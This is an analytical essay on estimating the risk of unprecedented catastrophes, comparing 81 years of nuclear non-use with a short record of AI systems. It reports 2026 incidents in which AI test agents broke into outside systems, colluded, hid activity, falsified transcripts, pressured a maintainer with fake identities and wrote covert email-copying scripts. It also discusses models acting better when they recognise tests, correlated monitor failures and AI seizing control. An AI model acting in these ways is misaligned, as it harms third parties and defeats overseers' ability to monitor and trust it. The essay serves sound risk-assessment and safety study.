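Some of these numbers are compatible because they describe different events. The Metaculus crowd's 1.2% for any use and the experts' 0.25% for a catastrophe could both be right if about one use in five killed more than 10 million people. For the superforecasters' 0.05% to be consistent with the same 1.2%, the share would have to be about one in twenty-four.

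A forecaster who gives a low number also may not think the world has become safer. A superforecaster could believe that the risk has averaged 0.05% a year since 1945 and is the same today, because 81 years of non-use fit that rate very well. Forecasters can therefore disagree about the past average, k, or both, and a single forecast does not show which.

Expert surveys have not followed a clear trend either. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7% a year. The 2005 survey that Rodriguez used implied 2.2% a year for a nuclear attack. A poll of 50 national security experts by the think tank PS21 (2015) gave a 6.8% risk of a catastrophic nuclear war over 20 years, or about 0.35% a year. The questions and panels changed each time, so these surveys cannot show how the danger changed.

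### Small disagreements that multiply

Experts' estimates can differ widely even when they consider the same event in the same crisis. At the Carnegie Endowment's three workshops in 2024, participants estimated the chance of each step from an initial clash to a nuclear strike on an American state. For one scenario involving China, the resulting probabilities differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such a strike would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

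Much of this disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. If a crisis has to pass through five steps, the chance of reaching the end is one in 100,000 when each step has a 10% chance, and one in ten billion when each has a 1% chance. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Estimates of any nuclear use usually involve fewer steps, which helps explain why the yearly rates in the table are much closer together.

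Participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. Assuming that the crisis ended in a strike on an American state, they gave their favourite route an average probability of 70% to 75%. But the group had at least five different favourites for every scenario, so most participants were much too confident in theirs, even if one of the favourites was right.

In the workshops, participants' estimates showed no relationship to their expertise, whereas Williams and colleagues found a fivefold gap between the estimates of experts and superforecasters. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a fivefold difference could easily have been missed with only 36 participants and estimates that varied by many powers of ten.

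### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. The Carnegie Endowment argues that they cannot do this for nuclear use, because calibrating such low probabilities would require many nuclear attacks and near misses. The experts gave a 95% chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave 99%. If none occurs, the result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to one. It would take some 73 such periods without a catastrophe, or about 1,500 years, to favour them by twenty to one.

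Forecasts about a particular crisis also can't be checked if the crisis never happens. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in the autumn of 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops in November, so nobody learned whether the estimate was reasonable. The estimate still apparently led the Biden administration to warn Moscow against nuclear use.

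Williams and colleagues tried to get around the delay by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers. Earlier research suggests that this can produce forecasts as accurate as those from people who expect to be scored against real events. But the method rewards people for knowing what experts think, so it cannot detect a mistake that most experts share. Most of the evidence for the superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, so their record doesn't fully solve the problem either.

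The survey's questions about events before 2030 offer a better test. If India and Pakistan fight a war that kills more than 500 people in a year, the experts' forecast of 20% will score better than the superforecasters' 6.5%, and otherwise it will score worse. Enough results of this kind could show which group is better at predicting conventional wars and the spread of nuclear weapons. They would be much weaker evidence about whether a president who is losing such a war would use a nuclear weapon.

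## What AI record is there to compare, and how would it be counted?

The formulas for nuclear non-use can also be applied to an AI catastrophe, another feared event that has not happened. They give alarming results, mainly because the AI record is only a few years long.

### What counts, and from when

An AI catastrophe is mass death, or a comparable irreversible loss, caused by an AI system or by people misusing one. None had occurred by late November 2026. That month the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events" but said they were so far occurring in cyberspace, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

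AI catastrophes are harder to define than nuclear use. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports testimony to a British public inquiry that AI tools had helped attackers in more than 30 cases worldwide, in which over 70 people died. That averages roughly two deaths per case, which is terrible but not mass death. It is also unclear how many victims would have lived if the attackers had used only a search engine.

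An AI catastrophe is enormous by definition, so its absence is better compared with the absence of a catastrophic nuclear war than with nuclear non-use. If the testimony is right, AI has already contributed to deaths on a smaller scale.

The start date is also less clear. Nuclear use became possible in July 1945, but nobody knows when AI became capable of causing a catastrophe, or whether it has yet. A convenient starting point is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of its ChatGPT chatbot. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that GPT-4 led all other models for roughly a year. But if GPT-4 could not have caused a catastrophe, a year without one is no evidence of safety, just as the years before the first Soviet bomb are no evidence about nuclear exchanges.

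### What the formulas give

About 3.7 years have passed since March 2023, so the time-invariant rule gives a 21% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year (1/4.7) and a 73% chance in the next ten (10/13.7). For nuclear use, the same rule gives 1.2% and 11%. The one-year figure for AI is 17 times as high only because the AI record is shorter.

The rule does not depend on what AI is or does, so it would give the same 21% for a catastrophe caused by any product released in March 2023 that had not yet caused one. A week after GPT-4's release, it would have given a 98% chance of catastrophe within a year. A later start date also raises the estimate. Counting from February 2025, when Anthropic began testing the hacking skills of its Claude models, gives 36% for the next year.

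These figures come almost entirely from the imaginary event that the rule adds to the record, which is why Sevilla and Erdil distrust the rule when the record is short. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends choosing a lower starting probability for unprecedented events, based on comparable cases or common sense.

Tom Davidson's version of the rule allows this. The table shows its results for three starting probabilities, with nuclear use for comparison.

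| Assumed chance in the first year | AI catastrophe in the next year | AI catastrophe in the next ten years | Nuclear use in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 44% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 8.9% | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

The highest and lowest starting probabilities differ by a factor of 100. After 81 years without nuclear use, the resulting estimates differ by a factor of only 12. After 3.7 years without an AI catastrophe, they still differ by a factor of 73, so an AI estimate made with this method stays fairly close to the starting probability.

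The AI record is too short to provide much evidence about the yearly risk. Eighty-one years without an event are about 4,700 times as probable if the risk is 0.1% a year as if it is 10%, but 3.7 years without one are only about 1.5 times as probable. The 3.7-year record gives a 95% upper bound of about 55% on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and hardly anyone would dispute that the chance is below that.

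The record therefore cannot settle disagreements between experts. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term. At a constant rate, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year. Humanity would then have had a 96% chance of surviving the past 3.7 years, compared with close to 100% if Marcus is right.

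### Counting by use

The AI record looks much longer if each conversation with a chatbot counts as one trial. Suppose people have had 10 billion conversations since March 2023 (the real number may be far higher). If none caused a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at three in 10 billion per conversation. If people have another 5 billion conversations next year, a risk at that bound would still make a catastrophe 78% likely.

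The general rule for exposure gives 5/(10 + 5), or 33%, for the same year. This is higher than the 21% from counting years because the example assumes AI use grows each year. A large number of past trials is reassuring only if the number of future trials is small in comparison.

Conversations also differ greatly in how much they test an AI system's safety. A billion requests for recipes and cover letters are little evidence of how dangerous a request for help with a biological weapon would be. They are even weaker evidence about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the riskiest use may happen before the public has access, because companies test new models internally, often with the usual safeguards switched off.

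### A record of many different systems

AI companies also keep replacing the system whose safety is in question. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the lead on its index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for a little over three months.

If each model's time in the lead is one trial, there have been about 18 trials without a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives the next leader a 5% chance of causing one. With seven new leaders a year, the chance of a catastrophe over the next year is about 27%. This calculation assumes that the next leader will be like the previous ones, but a new leader is by definition more capable than every model before it. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026.

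Seven weeks understates people's experience with each model, since they keep using it after a rival overtakes it. That experience helps in judging the old model, but the next one may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

### The incidents of 2026

AI has failed many times without causing a catastrophe. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has numbered its entries up to at least 1,697. Incident 1,697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The total is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe because it includes incidents like this, which could not have become one even with worse luck. Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 are more relevant.

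In July, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models by running them as agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how their test was scored. METR cautions that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

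According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached a limited amount of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and made the incident public on 21 July. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

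OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. In one case, harmful software that Claude released ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend.

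In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but called the margin "narrow" in several cases.

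The rate was about one run in 12 at AISI, which counted failed as well as successful break-ins, and one in 23,500 at Anthropic, which counted only successful ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out another difference, that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

AISI's own runs show how much the choice of model matters. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Testing only those five would have produced a clean record and no warning about Mythos 5. The ten bad runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

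### Near misses, minor accidents or neither?

A nuclear near miss is an event that would have led to nuclear use if one or two more things had gone wrong. None of these AI incidents came that close to catastrophe. In 1962, a nuclear weapon would have exploded if the captain of the submarine B-59 had fired his nuclear torpedo. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would only have improved their scores on a test, even if they had found everything they were looking for.

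Some of the incidents were near misses for smaller harms. The malicious code in AISI's test might have reached the software's users if one person had been less careful. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review were accidents rather than near misses.

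Dismissing them as minor accidents would still be a mistake. A bomb that burns in a crashed aircraft reveals little about whether a president will order a nuclear attack. But the agents in July exceeded their authority, cooperated without permission and hid what they were doing, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to involve agents that do these things. METR found that they had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Antena 3 reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, cited both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI case when he warned of a high risk that AI will take control within three years.

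The seals that eroded on successful space shuttle flights are a better comparison than either kind of nuclear incident. But engineers knew what would happen if the seals burned through, while nobody knows whether more capable AI agents would do anything that could kill people.

The evidence from Anthropic's three models is mixed. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then concluded it was still in a simulation. The newest model, an internal prototype, stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

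The count of zero catastrophes is reliable because nobody would overlook mass death, but the count of lesser failures is not. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old transcripts, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A company that has reported no such incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

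## Would a long run of powerful AI without catastrophe justify similar confidence?

If AI causes no catastrophe before 2104, its record will be as long as the record of nuclear non-use is now. The time-invariant rule would then put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the following year at 1.2%, as it does today for nuclear use. But that rule assumes a constant hazard rate, and AI systems change so quickly that their hazard rate could rise or fall greatly over eighty years.

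### A growing hazard and a shrinking one

The general rule for exposure, e/(E + e), also applies when the hazard changes, if more dangerous years count as more exposure. The two cases below illustrate this and are not forecasts. Both divide time into five-year periods and count the first period's exposure as one unit.

In the first case the hazard doubles every five years, perhaps because AI systems become more capable and people give them more authority. Successive five-year periods carry 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of exposure, so each new period carries slightly more than all the earlier ones combined. After three periods without a catastrophe, the past exposure is 7 units and the next period adds 8, which makes the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years 8/15, or 53%. After eight such periods, or 40 years, the chance is still 50.1%, and it stays above one half however long the run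 continues.

In the second case the hazard halves every five years, perhaps because developers get better at preventing failures. If the first period has 1 unit of hazard, the next three have 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the total never exceeds 2 units. After three quiet periods, 1.75 units have passed and 0.25 remain. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is therefore 0.25/2, or 1/8, which leaves a 7/8 chance that it never does. Ord notes that whenever the total hazard is bounded, a thing has some chance of lasting forever, and that chance rises with its age.

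The table shows the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years.

| Quiet years so far | Hazard doubles every five years | Hazard stays constant | Hazard halves every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 15 | 53% | 25% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 50.1% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 80 | 50.0% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

Whether the hazard is growing or shrinking affects the estimate much more than the length of the run does. If the hazard is growing, extending the run from 40 years to 80 hardly changes the estimate. After 40 years, the estimate for a growing hazard is about 250 times that for a shrinking one.

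The figure of one half depends on the virtual success in Sevilla and Erdil's rule, so someone with good reasons to think that AI began with a tiny hazard should use a lower figure. But a low starting point only delays the problem. Suppose the hazard rate was one in a million per five years at first and doubled every five years. The chance of getting through the first 80 years without a catastrophe would be 94%. If the next 20 years also passed without one, the chance of a catastrophe in the following five years would be about 65%.

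A hazard cannot keep doubling forever. If it levelled off after many doublings, all the past exposure would be equivalent to only about two periods at the new level, because the early decades would add almost nothing. The chance of a catastrophe in the next period would then be about one in three, and it would fall to one in 11 only after eight more periods at that level without a catastrophe.

### What engineers can learn from failure-free operation

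Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors face a similar problem. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and engineers need to know that a system meets it before the system carries passengers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence testing can give in a program's reliability. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate. If it has run for t₀ hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the time-invariant rule again. A program would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion.

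Their general formula for the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ. Here a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. Roughly, b is a number of imaginary hours without failure and a is a number of imaginary failures. Suppose an engineer can test a program for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million without failure. If a is 1, b has to be 999,000, so almost all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

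Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once every ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

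AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, often faster than real time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system has to respond only once a month and testing each response takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades of faster computers and found that other doubts matter more once testing is fast. One is whether the test can be trusted. A simulation may leave out whatever would make the system fail, or the program that marks the results may overlook a failure.

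Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method for combining test results with prior knowledge. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least reassuring answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. With the conservative method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles, and one who starts out 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

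The same formula shows that a few decades without a catastrophe would add little confidence that powerful AI is safe. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is at most 0.001%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. Forty years without a catastrophe would raise that confidence only from 90% to 90.4%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 years.

Elapsed time justifies more confidence if engineers use it to find and fix faults. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article includes data from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which engineers repaired faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time to 1,054, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs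 bring smaller gains.

In those data the hazard fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the testing time. If the hazard from AI fell at that pace, the chance of a catastrophe in the five years after 40 years without one would be about 6%. That is about half the estimate for a constant hazard, but almost 30 times the estimate for one that halves every five years. Even 6% may be too low, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes.

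### Does good behaviour now predict good behaviour later?

All of these calculations assume that future trials will be like past ones, but AI companies keep replacing their models. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that gets new software after driving 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% certain, it has to drive another 19 million miles. If they are 80% certain, it has to drive 170 million, far more than the old version did. This is because they had strong reasons to trust the old design and have only a weaker reason to trust the new one.

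A longer record for the old version increases confidence in the new one only up to a point. If that record becomes extraordinarily good, assessors must consider that the old version may have been exceptionally safe and the new one may not be. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) continues this work for cars whose software and surroundings keep changing.

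*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that an unbroken run of successes will eventually lower assessors' confidence if they start with too little and the result of one test may depend on the last. A long run may mean that a system is reliable, but it may also mean that conditions have stayed easy, as they do in most chatbot conversations.

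Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a more worrying reason to distrust the record. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he compares our position to King Lear's. Lear judged his daughters by how they treated him while he was king, then gave them his kingdom and learned how they treated him without it. We can observe how AI systems behave while people are in control, but they may behave differently if they could take control.

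Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system would seize control if it could. If such a system would always wait until it was strong enough, even decades of good behaviour while it is weak would leave the chance at 10%, because a system that would never seize control would behave the same way. If half of such systems would give themselves away early, good behaviour lowers the chance to 5.3%. If nine in ten would, it falls to 1.1%. The incidents of 2026 suggest that present agents are not very good at waiting or hiding, although investigators can only count the misconduct they find.

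Tests are even weaker evidence if a model can recognise them. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers reported that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they do. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate when it thinks nobody is checking is then 3% instead of 0.3%.

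A long record of real use avoids most of this second problem, but not the one Karnofsky raised. The nuclear record has a similar gap, because no nuclear-armed government has clearly faced conquest. But a government that has held back for decades could have used its weapons at any point, whereas an AI system that has not taken control may never have been able to.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

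The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will hand over power so suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect that a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone lets it make very consequential ones.

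If those who expect AI to gain authority gradually are right, people will give AI systems a little control, see how they use it, and then decide whether to give them more. Each increase will be small, so the record at one level will be a reasonable guide to the next.

On this view, AI also produces many small, recoverable failures that developers can learn from, which nobody has been able to do with nuclear use since 1945. These failures are also common enough to measure. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, about 8% of runs went wrong. If the institute introduced a new safeguard and the next 73 runs were clean, the rule of three would suggest that the rate had at least halved. This evidence would be much easier to collect than a record of 750 years without a catastrophe, though it assumes that the runs are independent and that the models do not recognise the test.

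AI systems are also easier to study than political leaders. Researchers can save a copy of a model, examine its internal workings and put it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, whereas historians cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different president. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help detect it. They would rather governments make society more resilient to failures than try to keep the technology in a few hands.

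The incidents of 2026 partly support them. The failures were recoverable, and investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done from their transcripts. But the agents caused these failures during testing, so slow adoption of AI by businesses would not have prevented them. Learning from a failure also takes time, during which a newer model may replace the one that failed.

Small failures also may not reveal the causes of large ones. A bridge designed to carry much more than its expected load will probably cope with a little extra traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same can't be assumed of software, because similar inputs can lead to completely different results. And even when small failures come first, an organisation may misread them, as NASA did before the loss of *Challenger*.

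Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for ordinary accidents, which should cause minor harm many times before they cause a disaster. It is less convincing for a system that has a reason to avoid minor failures until it can succeed at something larger. They would reply that researchers can look for such a system directly. The strength of that reply depends largely on how reliable those inspections become.

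### What would play the part of deterrence or a taboo?

People who trust the nuclear record usually think something has caused it, such as deterrence or a taboo. A long AI record would be more reassuring if it also had a cause likely to last.

Deterrence could restrain people who might misuse AI. A company may fear lawsuits, and a government may fear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from using AI to seek dominance. Each state would need to know roughly how far its rivals had got, which is harder to judge from outside than whether they have tested a nuclear bomb.

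It is less clear how anyone could deter an AI system. The threat of shutdown would deter only a system that has something to lose and expects to be caught. Punishing the misconduct that developers detect might also teach a system to hide its misconduct better. And deterrence cannot prevent a catastrophe that nobody intends.

A taboo needs a line everyone can recognise. Schelling thought that "no nuclear weapons" worked because it was simple, but "no AI" is not a realistic rule for a technology that people use all day. A narrower prohibition might be possible. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most other limits would depend on measuring how capable or independent a system is, so they would be harder to recognise, like a rule allowing "only small nuclear weapons". AI has also had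 no equivalent of Hiroshima to make people feel strongly about the line.

The number of actors matters as well. If each of nine nuclear-armed governments had a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in a given year, there would be a 0.9% chance of at least one doing so. With 1,000 equally careful companies, governments and criminal groups, the chance would be 63%. Restraint that works among nine governments could therefore fail among a thousand actors.

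### Do failed nuclear warnings discredit warnings about AI?

Someone who treats all warnings of technological disaster as one group can learn something from the nuclear ones. Suppose a Cold War pessimist put the yearly chance of nuclear use at 3%. Eighty-one years of non-use are about nine times as likely if the true chance was 0.3% as if it was 3%. If the pessimist had said 1%, the same comparison with a rate one-tenth as high would give a factor of only about two. So the record is a good reason to distrust people who make extreme warnings, but it says little against people who make moderate ones.

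How much of this applies to AI depends on whether people who warn about AI are making the same mistake as those who predicted nuclear use. C. P. Snow argued that if states built enough bombs, some would explode. Many who warn about AI argue instead that humans may not be able to control systems more capable than themselves. Snow's failed prediction is hardly any evidence against that.

Many people overestimated how fast the bomb would spread because they confused being able to build one with wanting one. This mistake could easily recur with AI, however. Someone who assumes that an AI system will do something because it could may be making the same error. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power helps guard against it.

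Some developments also came sooner than nuclear forecasters expected, as the first Soviet test did. The history therefore gives more reason to doubt predictions about how people will use a technology than predictions about how quickly they will develop it.

As with nuclear warnings, survival would be strong evidence against predictions that AI disaster was nearly certain, but weak evidence against those that gave it a low probability. Ten years of survival would be 20 times as likely with no risk as with a 95% chance of disaster, but only 1.1 times as likely as with Evan Hubinger's 10%.

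### Evidence other than elapsed time

Airlines and regulators can trust an aircraft before it has flown a billion hours because they also rely on evidence about its design and how engineers checked it. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments that an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would behave well even if nothing could stop it.

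The first argument is the easiest to test, because experts can try as hard as possible to make the system do something dangerous. But that argument will stop working if systems become capable enough. The third has to overcome Karnofsky's objection, which probably requires examining how a model reaches its decisions as well as what it does.

The second argument often involves several layers of protection, such as two AI monitors watching a third system. If each monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Suppose 1% of dangerous actions are hard to spot, and each monitor independently misses 10% of those and none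 of the others. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many as if all their failures were independent.

A safety case can also be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that if they rewrote their original article, they would put more emphasis on confidence in the argument. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 1% a year, the overall risk is about one in 10,000 a year. Almost all of that risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument, so having independent reviewers look for one may reduce the risk more than adding another layer of protection would.

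Littlewood and Strigini also warned that when nobody can prove a system meets a safety standard, regulators may settle for weaker evidence. They thought the aviation rules of the time did this by requiring a very low probability of failure and then accepting a method of certification that couldn't establish it. They considered it more honest to deploy a system with limited confidence, openly make a political decision to relax the requirement, or not deploy the system. Governments that demand safety cases for AI will face the same choice.

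More detailed records would help too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied software that decides when to override a self-driving car. Some logs record that this software made a mistake but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The paper found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously, and a count of zero AI catastrophes contains far less detail than these logs do.

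They also describe a difficulty that arises when someone stops an AI agent. If a car brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the reconstruction may be wrong. Developers who want to learn from an interrupted attack therefore need to keep enough data to replay it.

Developers could also expand the use of a new system in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using safe operation at one scale to support operation at a larger one. Under the exposure rule, a stage that adds 10% to all the exposure so far carries a 9% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 50% for a stage that doubles it. But seven 10% stages in a row also almost double the exposure, and together they carry about the same risk as the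 single large stage. Smaller stages are safer only if developers look for warning signs after each one and are willing to stop.

The most useful warning sign would be whether the hazard is rising or falling. Nobody can measure this from catastrophes that have not happened, but developers can track how often AI agents exceed their authority or deceive their users, and how much people use them. If use doubles every year and the failure rate per task halves every two years, the total number of failures still doubles every two years. The total falls only if the failure rate drops faster than use grows.
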